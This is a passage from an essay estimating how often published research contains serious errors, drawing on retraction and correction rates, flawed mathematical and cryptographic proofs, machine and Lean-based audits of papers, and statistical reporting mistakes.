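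The gaps between fields have a similar cause. Zhou and colleagues found about three retractions per 10,000 papers in physics and 32 in electrical engineering and computer science. Human–computer interaction, part of the second group, accounted for 0.06% of all publications in the index and 4.73% of all retractions, which works out to roughly one retracted paper in 12. Paper mills choose the fields where it is easiest to get a fake accepted, so these rates don't show that physicists reason ten times as carefully as computer scientists. Computer scientists also publish heavily in conference proceedings, which the indexes cover unevenly, and this can inflate the field's rate.

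### How Cokol's group corrected for scrutiny

Cokol's group found that journals with a high impact factor (the average number of citations to a journal's recent papers) retracted a larger share of their papers. Either these journals publish more flawed papers, or their readers catch more of the flaws.

The model therefore needs the chance that a paper published in each journal is flawed and the chance that a flaw leads to a retraction. Both can vary with the journal's impact factor. Cokol's group looked for values that would reproduce the retractions on record, then calculated how many papers the journals would have retracted if all of them had faced the same scrutiny as the top ones. They estimated between 0.1% and 1% of all papers, or 16 to 160 times the raw rate.

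A range that wide is not surprising, because the records give only the product of the chance that a paper is flawed and the chance that the flaw is caught. Suppose a famous journal retracts ten of its 10,000 papers and an obscure journal with as many papers retracts one. If both publish flawed papers equally often, the obscure journal has missed at least nine. If their readers are equally attentive, the famous journal publishes ten times as many flawed papers, and the obscure journal's figure needs no adjustment. Both calculations leave out the flaws that the famous journal's readers missed.

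Brembs (2015), in *Are more retractions due to more scrutiny*, favours the second explanation, arguing that top journals retract more because their papers have weaker methods and more fraud, and because their peer review is light. If Brembs is right, the adjustment by Cokol's group is too large.

The pattern behind the model has also reversed. Furuse found that in 2020–2022, retracted papers were less likely than papers overall to come from high-impact journals in 17 of 18 disease categories. For COVID-19, high-impact journals published 18.0% of all papers but only 5.6% of the retracted ones, so a paper in one of them was about a quarter as likely to be retracted as a paper elsewhere. A likely explanation is that paper mills sell mainly to obscure journals, and publishers have begun to retract those papers in bulk. The reasoning of Cokol's group would instead imply that obscure journals now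 get the most scrutiny, which seems less likely.

The retraction rate for 2022 papers, 0.41%, now falls within the range that Cokol's group predicted. This is weak support for their model, because they could not have foreseen the Hindawi clean-up and most of these retractions did not involve honest mistakes.

### How many retractions are for honest error

Retractions for honest error are the relevant ones for setting a prior on whether a carefully written risk report is wrong. Researchers have disagreed sharply about how many of these there are.

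Nath and colleagues, in *Retractions in the research literature* (2006), attributed about 62% of retractions to unintentional error and 27% to misconduct. According to Retraction Watch's *Majority of retractions are due to misconduct* (2012), Fang, Steen and Casadevall attributed only 21.3% to error and 67.4% to misconduct, which included fraud or suspected fraud (43.4%), duplicate publication (14.2%) and plagiarism (9.8%).

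The difference seems to come mainly from the sources they used. Nath's group relied on retraction notices, which authors often write themselves, and an author who has faked data has a strong motive to call it a mistake. Fang's group also read news stories and reports from the US Office of Research Integrity, and changed the cause of retraction for 158 papers as a result. Steen, working alone, had earlier studied about a third as many retractions and attributed 73.5% of them to error, but that category included papers whose notices gave no reason.

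Later counts are closer to Fang's. A study of more than 5,000 retracted papers from five decades found misconduct in 62.3%, according to Relias Media's *Too Many Scientific Articles End Up Retracted*. Bradford gives 60% as of April 2026. Honest error accounts for less than the remaining 40%, which also includes retractions with no stated reason and mistakes by publishers.

The kind of misconduct has changed as well. For 2024 and 2025, Zhou and colleagues attribute over 6,400 retractions to fake peer review, 2,300 to paper mills, 2,100 to AI-generated content and 1,800 to manipulated citations. Many papers fall into more than one group. Journals often retract papers for fake peer review without anyone establishing whether the results are wrong.

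### Corrections

Corrections may be a better record of honest error than retractions, since journals use them for mistakes that authors are willing to admit, but most of these mistakes are minor. In the review of clinical-trial errata described earlier, six of 38 errors (16%) affected a study's conclusions. With so few cases, the long-run share could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 30%.

That 16% is a share of *corrected errors*, so it can't be used as the chance that a new paper is wrong. If 2% of the papers in some field had a correction, and 16% of those corrections changed a conclusion, about three in 1,000 papers would have had a conclusion changed. The share of papers that get corrected depends heavily on custom, and a journal that publishes many corrections may just be more conscientious than others.

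### What a retraction rate can bound

A retraction rate gives a lower bound on serious flaws only if it excludes retractions for other reasons. Plagiarism and duplicate publication made up 24% of the retractions that Fang's group studied, and a plagiarised argument can be sound. Honest errors made up 21.3%. Applying that share to the OpenAlex rate of about three in 10,000 gives a lower bound for honest errors of roughly six in 100,000. This is only a rough guide, because the 21.3% comes from biomedicine and the OpenAlex rate covers all of science.

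That is well below the one in 1,000 that Ord and colleagues used. Their figure would be right if journals retracted only about one in 16 of the papers with serious honest errors. This is quite believable, since the earlier worked example of the detection formula implied one in 20. So one in 1,000 is a reasonable guess for published science as a whole, but most of the support for it comes from evidence about how many errors readers and journals miss.

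A retraction rate can't provide an upper bound on how often papers are wrong. Zhou and colleagues found that journals retracted 17 in 10,000 mathematics papers in 2022, the peak year. Yet a third of the careful reviews in Lamport's sample reported a serious error, which is nearly 200 times that rate. Retraction counts also leave out work that never reached a journal or conference, such as the mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew. Many risk reports never reach one either, so no editor will retract them if they turn out to be wrong.

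## Flawed proofs in mathematics, and theorems that survive them

*Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (Greiffenhagen, 2023) explains why mathematical papers are usually no easier to check than medical ones, even though they report no experiments. A proof in the strict sense is a list of statements, each following from earlier ones by a rule of logic. Published proofs leave out most of these steps, because few people could follow an argument written out in full. Authors write "it is easy to see that" and expect readers to fill in the missing steps, which may take an expert half an hour or several months.

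Journals often send a mathematics paper to only one referee. Greiffenhagen interviewed 87 journal editors and found that referees seldom read a proof line by line. They check the places where they know such an argument could go wrong, and anything that looks suspicious. Nearly everyone interviewed thought that the author is mainly responsible for correctness. *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics* (Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove, 2010) reports a survey of 13 editors, only about half of whom expected referees to check every detail. It also quotes a mathematician who admits that a referee with a deadline and a 50-page paper by a famous author tends to believe the proof.

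Referees rarely find outright mistakes. More often they find a *gap*, a place where they can't see how one statement follows from the last. Many gaps are harmless because the author checked the details and left them out to save space, but in other cases the author never checked them. A *wrong step* is worse because the statement doesn't follow from what came before, though there may be another way to prove the theorem. If the theorem is false, the proof can't be repaired. A gap that nobody can fill and a wrong step that the proof needs are both serious flaws, but neither necessarily means that the conclusion is false.

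### How some well-known failures ended

In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that any map can be coloured with four colours so that no two neighbouring countries have the same colour. Every map has a country with at most five neighbours. Kempe removed this country, assumed the rest of the map was already coloured this way, and then put the country back. If its neighbours used all four colours, he freed one by swapping two colours along a chain of countries. With five neighbours this can take two swaps, and in 1890 Percy Heawood found a map where making both swaps gives two neighbouring countries the same colour.

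Mathematicians accepted Kempe's flawed proof of the four color theorem for 11 years. The theorem is nevertheless true, and Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with the help of a computer. Their proof also had gaps, according to Grayson (2018), and a computer did not verify a complete proof until 2005.

Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had a gap that referees caught before publication. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Wiles announced the proof in June 1993, and two referees spent the summer checking it, emailing him questions every day. One step needed an upper limit on the size of an algebraic object called a Selmer group, and Wiles's method did not provide it. In September 1994 Wiles and Richard Taylor found a way round the problem. Few papers get nearly this much attention from referees.

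The false theorem that Voevodsky and Kapranov published in 1990 lasted much longer. Simpson announced a counterexample in 1998 but could not say which step of their proof was wrong. Voevodsky and Kapranov had already considered a similar objection and convinced each other that it didn't apply. Voevodsky remained sure of their paper until 2013, although Simpson's contradicted it.

Voevodsky discovered another of his errors in 1999–2000, while he was lecturing on one of his own papers and the mathematician Pierre Deligne was taking notes and checking every step. The proof of a key lemma (a smaller result used to prove a larger one) was wrong, and the lemma could not be saved as he had stated it. But a weaker lemma was enough for everything he had built on the original.

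Mathematicians can also discover that a theorem is false when somebody proves a result that contradicts it. The Busemann–Petty problem asks whether a symmetric convex body must have a larger volume than another if every slice through its centre is larger. In the 1990s Gaoyong Zhang published a supposed proof in *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, that the four-dimensional cube is not an "intersection body", meaning that no body has central slices whose sizes match the cube's radius in every direction. This implied that the answer to the problem in four dimensions is no. Alexander Koldobsky then showed that such a body exists, and Zhang published a second paper in the *Annals* proving that the answer is yes. Duchin uses this case in *Failure Modes for Proofs* to argue that mathematicians more often discover a false theorem through a counterexample or an impossible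 consequence than by finding the mistake in its proof.

Sometimes nobody knows whether a theorem is true after its proof fails. Bernstein's collection in *Proof errors* includes the 2007 retraction of a theorem from the *Annals*, in which Semyon Alesker wrote, "We do not know if Theorem A is true."

### Attempts at a rate

People were trying to estimate how often published proofs are wrong long before computers could check them. In 1935, the Belgian mathematician Maurice Lecat published *Erreurs de Mathématiciens des origines à nos jours*, a 167-page book of mathematicians' mistakes. According to Greiffenhagen, it contains 500 errors by 330 people. The book shows that errors are common among mathematicians good enough to be worth cataloguing, but an error rate can't be calculated from it because Lecat did not count the correct papers.

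Several mathematicians have guessed what share of mathematics papers are flawed. In 1972 Philip Davis reported that a past editor of *Mathematical Reviews* had put it at 50%, "somewhat in jest". Richard Hamming attributed a similar remark to Ralph Boas, who also edited *Mathematical Reviews*, that most of the new results were true but perhaps half the proofs were plain wrong. These may well be two reports of one conversation. According to Gwern, an acquaintance of Lamport guessed a third, while a friend of Anders Sandberg thought that fewer than 1% of papers were this flawed. The highest guess is over 50 times the lowest. Nobody said exactly what counted as flawed, so different definitions may explain some of the gap.

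In 2013, Joseph Grcar compared the number of published corrections with the number of papers in different fields. He concluded, as quoted by gaddeswarup (2013) in *Errors in mathematics literature*, that mathematics has a low correction rate but probably not a low error rate. He measured only the correction rate. His claim about the error rate rests on general considerations about how mathematicians work, and he suggested that a culture of perfection discourages them from discussing mistakes. Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, similarly says that corrections mostly remain in the "folklore" of the community. If so, a newcomer to a field may have no way of learning which of its published theorems the experts no longer believe.

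Lamport's figure of one third is better than any of these, because it counts both the flawed papers and the sound ones. With 28 failed arguments in 84 reviews, the usual 95% interval runs from 24% to 44%. But this interval accounts only for chance variation in a random sample, and the sample wasn't random. All the papers were in or near ring theory, a branch of algebra, and one man reviewed them all. Lamport sees no reason to expect other fields to be very different, though he has no data on them. The true rate in ring theory could also be higher, since even a careful reviewer misses errors.

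Lamport also had to judge which errors were serious. He classified the first 51 reviews twice, about 25 years apart, and found 17 errors both times. One review was borderline the second time, and he counted it as free of error to match the earlier total. The counts still suggest that his standard hadn't changed much.

People, including Lamport himself, have also misquoted the figure. In *Errors in Proofs* (2019), he apologised for having said in talks over the previous ten years that a third of papers contain incorrect *theorems*, when he should have said incorrect proofs or theorems. In the full sample, 33% of papers had incorrect proofs or theorems, and 13% had incorrect theorems.

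### How often the theorem survives

In Lamport's sample, 17 of the 28 failed arguments (61%) were for theorems that the reviewer did not report as false. With so few cases, the long-run share could be from about 42% to 76%. Some of those 17 theorems may still be false.

Other evidence suggests a higher share. Gwern repeats a story from the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota about David Hilbert's collected papers. The publishers found so many errors that they hired Olga Taussky-Todd to correct them, which took her three years. She made no major changes to any theorem, except in one late paper that claimed to prove the continuum hypothesis (a statement about the sizes of infinite sets). In *More Wrong Things I Said in Papers*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls four substantive mathematical errors in his published work, none of which affected a paper's main message.

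Boas's remark also implies a high rate of survival, if by "most" he meant about 90% of results. Suppose half of all proofs are wrong. The false 10% of results must all have wrong proofs, so they make up a fifth of the results with wrong proofs, and the other four fifths survive. If only 70% of results were true, two fifths would survive.

The published record probably understates how often theorems survive flawed proofs. False theorems get noticed because a counterexample is easy to check and worth publishing. A true theorem has no counterexample, so someone has to find the bad step by reading the proof. Many wrong proofs of true theorems must therefore still be undiscovered. For this reason, Bernstein's list, which contains many false or unproven theorems, is not a sound basis for estimating a survival rate.

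A reasonable guess from all this is that 60% to 90% of theorems survive the failure of their published proof. Combined with Lamport's one third, that would mean 3% to 13% of papers have a false main result. Both ranges are loose, and a theorem may count as surviving even if its statement had to be changed. *Errata for ring theory literature*, an online catalogue for the field that Lamport's sample came from, includes a theorem that held once somebody had slightly sharpened its statement, and a false claim that all the prime ideals of a certain ring are maximal.

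Many theorems survive flawed proofs because mathematicians seldom try to prove something unless they already have good reason to believe it. They have usually worked out small cases by hand or computer and seen that the statement fits with theorems they trust. That evidence remains even if the proof fails. For example, the early users of calculus reasoned with infinitely small quantities that they sometimes treated as zero and sometimes not. Most of their results still held when later mathematicians proved them properly, because they had been getting sensible answers all along. Brent (2021), in *Some instructive mathematical errors*, argues that using software such as Maple or Sage could have prevented some published errors or caught them sooner.

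Mathematicians also test a theorem after publication by using it. The mathematician Vaughan Jones compared this to debugging a program, where the programmer's confidence comes from consistent output and not from a proof that the program is correct. But later papers can also inherit an error. Two of the theorems in Lamport's sample were false because they relied on other papers in the sample. Voevodsky told Quanta Magazine (2015) that as mathematics grows larger and more complex "there is a danger of an accumulation of mistakes."

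Mathematicians' shared intuition can be wrong for decades. Hilbert's 21st problem asks whether linear differential equations of a certain kind always exist with a prescribed monodromy group (a description of how the solutions change when one follows them around the equation's singular points). In 1908 Josip Plemelj published a solution concluding that they do, as Hilbert had expected. Plemelj still believed this when he died in 1967, but Andrei Bolibruch found a counterexample in 1989. Bernstein's list includes a similar case, a 1961 theorem by Jan-Erik Roos that many people used before Amnon Neeman published a counterexample in 2002.

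Sandberg suspects that this sense for the truth is limited to the field a person trained in. Gwern quotes him as doubting that people who assess risks have anything similar, perhaps because their subject is interdisciplinary and messy. They also get little practice, since most of the disasters they study have never happened. The conclusions of risk reports may therefore not survive bad arguments as often as theorems survive bad proofs.

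### Security proofs in cryptography

Cryptographers use proofs to decide whether an encryption scheme is safe. Such a proof is usually a *reduction*. It shows that anyone who could break the scheme could also break one of its components, which cryptographers have studied for years and believe to be secure. If the reduction is wrong, the scheme may offer no protection even if the component is secure.

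This happened to OCB2, which Phillip Rogaway published in 2004 with a security proof. OCB2 is a *mode of operation*, a recipe for encrypting long messages with a cipher that handles only short blocks. It was also supposed to let the receiver detect any tampering. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) included it in a standard in 2009. In 2018 Inoue and Minematsu, in *Cryptanalysis of OCB2*, showed how to forge messages after seeing the encryption of one message. They noted that many people had believed OCB2 was secure because of its proofs.

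The flaw was in how OCB2 used a component called XEX*, which modifies the cipher according to a block's position in the message. XEX* uses one method for ordinary blocks and another for the last block, and it is secure only if both methods are never used at the same position. An attacker can break this condition by taking an encrypted two-block message and sending the receiver an altered version with one block. The receiver then treats the first block as the last one, whereas the sender treated it as an ordinary block. The attacker can work out the code that marks the altered message as genuine, so the receiver accepts a message that the sender never wrote.

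Inoue and Minematsu were rereading OCB2's security proof for educational purposes when they saw what looked like a tiny flaw. They strongly believed the design was secure, so they first tried to fix the flaw. Two weeks after they published their attack, Bertram Poettering announced the first steps towards reading encrypted messages, and three days later Tetsu Iwata could recover them in full. The four combined their results in *Cryptanalysis of OCB2: Attacks on Authenticity and Confidentiality* (Inoue, Iwata and colleagues, 2019), where they also proposed repairs that they could prove secure and reported that ISO was removing OCB2 from its standards. Their attacks don't work on OCB1 or OCB3, the versions before and after OCB2.

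Bernstein lists other flawed proofs. In 2024 two groups independently found an error in a 2007 proof for XCB, a disk-encryption mode, and showed that XCB lacks the security that the proof was supposed to establish. But a scheme can still be secure when its proof is wrong. In 2001 Victor Shoup found a gap in the 1994 security proof for OAEP, a method of preparing messages for RSA encryption. Other cryptographers soon proved that OAEP is secure when used with RSA, although their guarantee was numerically weaker.

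There are at least two reasons to expect fewer theorems to survive flawed proofs in cryptography than in pure mathematics. First, checking that some encrypted messages look random reveals little about what a clever attacker could do, so the proof may be most of the evidence that a scheme is secure. Second, a theorem that fails only in one odd case is often still useful after a small correction, but an attacker will look for the odd case and use it every time.

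Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes have criticised "provable security" since 2004, arguing that the theorem-and-proof style of pure mathematics is often of limited relevance to cryptography. Their later survey, which Bernstein also lists, collects many flawed proofs. It also describes how people read too much into correct theorems, since a proof may cover only the kinds of attack its author thought of. The cryptographer Oded Goldreich replied in a 2006 essay, *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, that their critique had basic philosophical flaws and misunderstood what theoretical research in the field had achieved. OCB2 gives some support to each side. People had false confidence in it for 14 years because of its proof, but Inoue and Minematsu found the attack by reading that proof closely, and without a written proof they would have had no such error to work from.

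## Error rates found by checking papers with machines

Inoue and Minematsu found the flaw in OCB2 because they happened to reread a 14-year-old proof. Few published proofs get a second reading like that, but since 2025 researchers have used two methods to check thousands of papers with software.

One method is to have a language model check a paper for mistakes, as a referee would. This works on any paper and can catch a false theorem, a wrong sum, or a table that contradicts the text. But the model may also misread a sound argument or miss a bad one, so its error counts mean little until someone measures its precision and recall.

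The other method is formal verification. A person or an AI rewrites a theorem and its proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows by a rule of logic. Authors can't skip a step by calling it easy or rely on an assumption they never wrote down. For example, if a step needs a set to have at least one member and the theorem doesn't include that condition, the kernel rejects the step until somebody adds it. But the kernel can't check whether the Lean version of a theorem is what the author meant, or whether a correct theorem about some equations describes the real world. In the terms used by Ord and colleagues, a Lean proof removes nearly all doubt about the calculations but none about the theory or the model.

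### What language models find and miss

*K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) includes a test of how many errors language models miss. The team listed 717 mistakes in 200 preprints (papers posted online before peer review), mostly in numerical analysis, and gave the uncorrected papers to 11 models. Most of the listed mistakes came from corrections that the authors made in later versions. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, found 77% of the mistakes, including 45 of the 47 serious ones, which had no known repair or would need an essentially new proof or a much weaker result.

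On average, the models found 53% of the broken proof steps, 44% of the missing or violated premises, and 35% of the passages with claims stronger than the mathematics supported. All 11 models missed the same 72 mistakes. Even GPT-6 Astra found every listed mistake in only 46% of the papers.

These results are still much better than those of the human reviewers in the planted-error trials, but they probably overstate the models' ability to find errors. The authors had noticed most of these mistakes themselves, and mistakes that nobody has noticed may be harder to find. The test also did not penalise false alarms, which favoured GPT-6 Astra because it reported about 15 problems per paper, while the other models reported between two and seven.

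MathArena, a project that evaluates AI systems on mathematics, looked only for false theorems. Tim Gehrunger, one of the researchers, describes the study in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026). The team had GPT-6.1 Sol extract the main theorems from papers on arXiv, the main preprint server for mathematics, and search for explicit counterexamples. A further step verified each counterexample and graded it as an edge case (the author's intent is clear but the literal statement has a gap), a minor error (the repair is simple) or a major error (a central claim needs reworking).

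Of 656 papers from January 2025 to July 2026, 5.95% had a major error, 30% a minor one and 28% an edge case. The other 36% had no counterexample. Of 137 papers from August and September 2026, 1.46% had a major error.

That later rate is based on only two papers with major errors. Its usual 95% interval runs from 0.2% to 5.2%, which overlaps with the earlier rate's interval of 4.4% to 8.0%. If the true rate had stayed the same, the later sample would have had about a 2% chance of containing two or fewer major errors. If it had contained four, the chance of seeing that many or fewer would have been 13%. So the drop in major errors is probably real, but the evidence for it is fragile. The drop in counterexamples of any grade, from 64% of papers to 39%, is far too large to be due to chance.

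Gehrunger thinks a likely explanation for the drop is that some authors now run an AI check and fix what it finds before they post a paper. Over a quarter of arXiv papers acknowledged using AI in those two months. He also suggests a model may have more trouble finding errors in an argument that an AI helped write. In that case, the true error rate may have fallen much less than the counts did. The earlier 5.95% is the better base rate for now, because it rests on 39 papers.

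The 6% figure is a rate of false conclusions, so it should be compared with the 13% of papers in Lamport's sample that had an incorrect result, not the 33% that had a failed argument. A search for counterexamples can't find a broken proof of a true theorem. If 60% to 90% of theorems with failed proofs are still true, as estimated earlier, a 6% rate of false theorems would mean that 15% to 60% of papers have a failed proof.

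*From Euler to Today* (Rivin, 2025) covered far more papers, but its results are much harder to trust. Rivin's system writes its own proof of a paper's theorems and compares it with the published one. A table in the version dated 14 November 2025 lists errors in 11.4% of 20,666 papers on dynamical systems, 9.6% of 23,761 on numerical analysis, 6.1% of 3,720 on category theory and 3.6% of 446 on geometric topology. Elsewhere, the same version gives the rate for category theory as 0%. It also gives the total number of papers as over 37,000 in one place and over 65,000 in another, while the table's rows add up to 48,996. The table's figures are the best ones to use because the table shows the counts behind each rate. The 0% may be left over from an earlier draft.

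A bigger problem is that Rivin did not measure the system's precision. He emphasizes errors in seven works by the 18th-century mathematician Leonhard Euler, but for four of the seven, the system classified both Euler and itself as wrong. If a checker often fails to prove the theorem itself, its judgment that someone else failed is weak evidence. Rivin also suggests that results in category theory are easier to analyze automatically, so the differences in error rates between fields may reflect the checker's abilities more than the mathematicians' accuracy.

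### How serious the mistakes in AI papers are

*To Err Is Human* used an automated checker to look for any objective mistake, even a wrong cross-reference, in 2,500 papers from ICLR, NeurIPS and TMLR, three leading venues for AI research. The checker flagged at least one mistake in 99.2% of the papers and an average of 4.66 per paper. Its precision was 83.2%, which implies about 3.9 real mistakes per paper. Some of the false alarms came from the software that converted PDFs to text, which in one case dropped a square root sign from a correct formula.

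Human readers judged about a third of the confirmed mistakes to be "substantive". This overstates the share in a typical paper, because they saw only papers in which the checker had already flagged a substantive mistake. The checker flagged at least one substantive mistake in 27% of all 2,500 papers.

About one in six of the mistakes the checker flagged weren't mistakes. The checker called 76 of the confirmed mistakes substantive, and the human readers agreed that 62 of them were. Correcting for both lowers the 27% to roughly 18%. But the human readers also judged 24 mistakes substantive that the checker had called minor, and the checker missed 40% of planted mistakes, so the true share could well be above 18%.

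"Substantive" is also a weaker standard than a serious flaw, since it includes anything that might confuse a typical reader. One such mistake overstated the size of a dataset by a factor of 100. A far more serious one, in a 2020 paper on optimal control, invalidated three of the paper's four main theoretical results. The study did not count how many papers had errors that serious, so it gives no rate for them. Its results do suggest that the problem is growing, since the number of flagged mistakes per NeurIPS paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025.

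### What Lean reveals about published theorems

For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues spent ten months translating the statements of the main theorems in 50 recent *Annals* papers into Lean by hand. They left the proofs for others to supply. After reviewing their own work, they had two AI models look for discrepancies between the Lean statements and the papers.

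In seven of the 50 papers, the models found that the published theorem was false as written because it lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one. One theorem about polynomials fails for degree 2, so it needs the degree to be at least 3. Another holds only if a certain set is not empty. The team's own review had already caught slips in two more papers, for a total of nine out of 50, or 18%. None was a serious flaw, and any expert would have read the theorems as intended.

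By 2 October 2026, other people had submitted Lean proofs of 40 of the 50 theorems, nearly all of them with AI systems, so at least 80% of the theorems are true once the missing assumptions are added. The lack of a Lean proof is no evidence against the other ten. The Lean proofs may differ from the published ones, so they don't show that the published arguments were sound. The sample also over-represents theorems that are easy to state in Lean. Browning and colleagues graded all 207 *Annals* papers from the period on a five-point scale of difficulty, and none of the 50 theorems came from the 74 papers in the two hardest grades.

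A more damaging error emerged in 2026, when the physicist Joseph Tooby-Smith used Lean to check a 2006 paper on the two Higgs doublet model, an extension of standard particle physics with a second set of Higgs fields. The paper's main theorem was false. A single case can't provide an error rate, but it shows that a false theorem can stay in print for 20 years in physics too. Even if Lean had verified the theorem, that would not have shown whether nature has a second set of Higgs fields.

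### When the translation is wrong

Browning and colleagues made more mistakes than the papers contained. The AI models found errors in 11 of the team's 50 Lean statements (22%), although experts had written these by hand and reviewed them in depth. In an error of this kind, called a *misformalisation*, the Lean statement differs from the theorem it is supposed to express, so a flawless proof of the statement can fail to prove the theorem.

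Misformalisation is common in other collections too. *Formal Conjectures* (Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues, 2026) presents a public collection of mathematical problems written in Lean, many of them unsolved. Browning and colleagues report that by October 2026 it had 3,604 statements and its maintainers had merged 511 fixes for misformalisations. That is about one fix for every seven statements, though a single statement may need several fixes, and nobody knows how many errors remain. The research group Epoch AI, in *announcing frontiermath erdos*, describes a test for AI systems that takes 50 of its 68 problems from this collection. Epoch AI says a Lean check makes an AI's solution trustworthy only if the problem was formalised correctly.

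The kernel is also a program, and in 2026 a bug was found in it. A kernel bug could in principle let a false theorem through, so people usually run important proofs through a second checker, written independently by others. Misformalisation is a far more common danger, and a second checker doesn't prevent it.

This makes it hard to interpret the largest audit so far. In December 2026 Google DeepMind released a collection of papers in mathematics and computer science that its Gemini 4 model had translated into Lean. When Gemini couldn't prove a statement, it sometimes looked for a counterexample and proved in Lean that the statement was false. miho writes in *Google DeepMind obrací role a nechává AI prověřovat lidskou matematiku* that the collection holds 25,031 papers. The AI reported a refuted main result in about 4% of them, and differences in wording or other smaller issues in 75%. In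 another news report, *倒反天罡！谷歌AI狂查28000篇人类论文，重验2300年人类数学史* (2026), 新智元 counts 1,109 papers with a refuted result and says that nobody had yet contacted the original authors.

Google DeepMind doesn't present the 4% as an error rate. The project's website, *Formal Papers*, calls the collection experimental. The Lean kernel has checked the proofs, but people still need to verify that the formal statements match the papers.

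In the *Annals* audit, the AI models found significant problems with 18 papers, of which 11 came from the translators and seven from the papers themselves. As a rough guide, if Google DeepMind's 1,109 flags split the same way, about 430 would be real, or 1.7% of the collection. The true split could be quite different, because this time an AI did the translating and had to claim a disproof before it flagged anything.

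Some of the real errors are also easy to repair. A paper on Bayesian learning assumed that a measure of error reaches its lowest value, but the measure can keep approaching zero without ever reaching it. Gemini added the missing condition and proved the corrected theorems. Other cases look worse. Gemini flagged three claims in a paper from the peer-reviewed ICALP 2026 conference and offered no repair. Its objection was that a rule the paper adds to strengthen a proof system already follows from the original rules.

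### Mathematics that machines write

AI systems now write proofs as well as check them, and they make the same kinds of mistakes. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, all by an internal model. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of them the next day because of a single sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on.

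Three in 722 is 0.4% after one day, already ten times the share of papers in OpenAlex that journals ever retract. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that another 14 proofs had needed repairs by 10 October, which they consider normal for mathematics at the frontier. Including these raises the rate to 2.4% after four days. Both figures are lower bounds on the error rate, since even experts can't read 722 manuscripts in four days. But these manuscripts also got far more attention than most new papers, so a comparison with journal retractions is weak evidence of whether the AI makes more mistakes than people do.

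The three withdrawals also show how errors spread when many results depend on each other. The release includes a 62-page solution to a version of Hilbert's tenth problem, the question of whether any algorithm can determine if an equation has a solution in fractions. The proof relies on two other new results from the same release. If each of those had a 2% chance of being flawed, and the flaws were independent, the solution would have about a 4% chance of failing because of them, in addition to the chance of an error in its own 62 pages.

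Lean can remove most of this doubt. Leech and colleagues report that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof, but that four days after the release nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. 新智元 reports that researchers later found some mismatches between the Lean code and the text of the manuscripts. Mismatches are easier to rule out for some theorems than for others. One of OpenAI's results concerns the zeta function, which describes how the prime numbers are spaced. Its proof takes 199 pages, but the formal statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition from Lean's shared library. A mathematician who has read the formal statement carefully has little reason to worry about errors in the long proof.

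Few risk reports could benefit in the same way, because their conclusions depend on measurements, estimates and judgements about what to leave out. A Lean version would have to include all of these as assumptions. It would at least provide a complete list of them, which might be its most useful result.

### Rates by severity

The table gives the share of papers with each kind of error. The errors in the last four rows are the closest to the serious flaws that matter for a prior, though the figure for Google DeepMind's collection includes an unknown number of mistranslations.

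| Kind of error | Papers | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any flagged mistake | 2,500 AI papers | 99% | *To Err Is Human* |
| Main theorem false as written, intent clear | 656 arXiv papers | 28% | Proofs and Prompts |
| Missing assumption, usually trivial | 50 *Annals* papers | 14% | Browning and colleagues |
| Main theorem false, simple repair | 656 arXiv papers | 30% | Proofs and Prompts |
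| Flagged as possibly substantive | 2,500 AI papers | 27% | *To Err Is Human* |
| Central claim needs reworking, to July 2026 | 656 arXiv papers | 6% | Proofs and Prompts |
| Central claim needs reworking, August–September 2026 | 137 arXiv papers | 1.5% | Proofs and Prompts |
| Main result refuted in Lean, unconfirmed | 25,031 papers | 4% | miho |
| Withdrawn within a day | 722 OpenAI manuscripts | 0.4% | Retraction Watch |

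## Slips in calculation and error margins that were too narrow

Most risk reports contain far more arithmetic than proof. Their numbers pass through spreadsheets, statistical software and copied tables, and someone can mistype one at any step. Readers can sometimes catch these slips without the original data by checking whether the published numbers are consistent with each other.

Statistical tests are the easiest calculations to check. A researcher reduces the data to a test statistic, then calculates a p-value, the probability of getting a statistic at least that extreme if there were no real effect. By convention, a result with a p-value below 0.05 is called "significant". The p-value follows from the test statistic and the degrees of freedom (a number that depends mostly on the sample size), so anyone who has all three can check the p-value by recalculating it.

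García-Berthou and Alcaraz (2004), in *Incongruence between test statistics and P values in medical papers*, recalculated p-values from the test statistics reported in 32 papers in *Nature* and 12 in the *BMJ*, a medical journal. They found mismatches in 21 of 181 results in *Nature* (11.6%) and 7 of 63 in the *BMJ* (11.1%). Most looked like copying or rounding mistakes. For example, one *Nature* paper gave a p-value of 0.014 where recalculation gave 0.0014. Only one mismatch, 0.4% of the results checked, changed whether a result was statistically significant.

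Their own paper had a worse mistake. It also reported that the last digits of statistics in *Nature* were too uneven to be due to chance, and took this as a sign of careless rounding. Jeng (2006), in *Error in statistical tests of error in statistical tests*, pointed out that their test compared the digits with a distribution that allows values such as 2.68, which no digit can have. A correct test gives a p-value of 0.69 instead of less than 0.0005. This doesn't affect the 11% figure. Recalculating the paper's p-values would not have exposed the error, because they were consistent with the test statistics even though the test was the wrong one.

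### A quarter of a million p-values

Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, used a program called statcheck to test whether p-values in eight psychology journals matched their test statistics. Of the 258,105 p-values it found in 16,695 articles, 9.7% did not match, and 1.4% were on the wrong side of the 0.05 significance threshold. About half of the articles had at least one mismatch, and 12.9% had at least one that changed whether the result was statistically significant.

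Some of the 1.4% are harmless. If an author types a test statistic of 12.03 as 1.203, statcheck reports a mismatch that affects significance, even though the p-value and the conclusion are correct.

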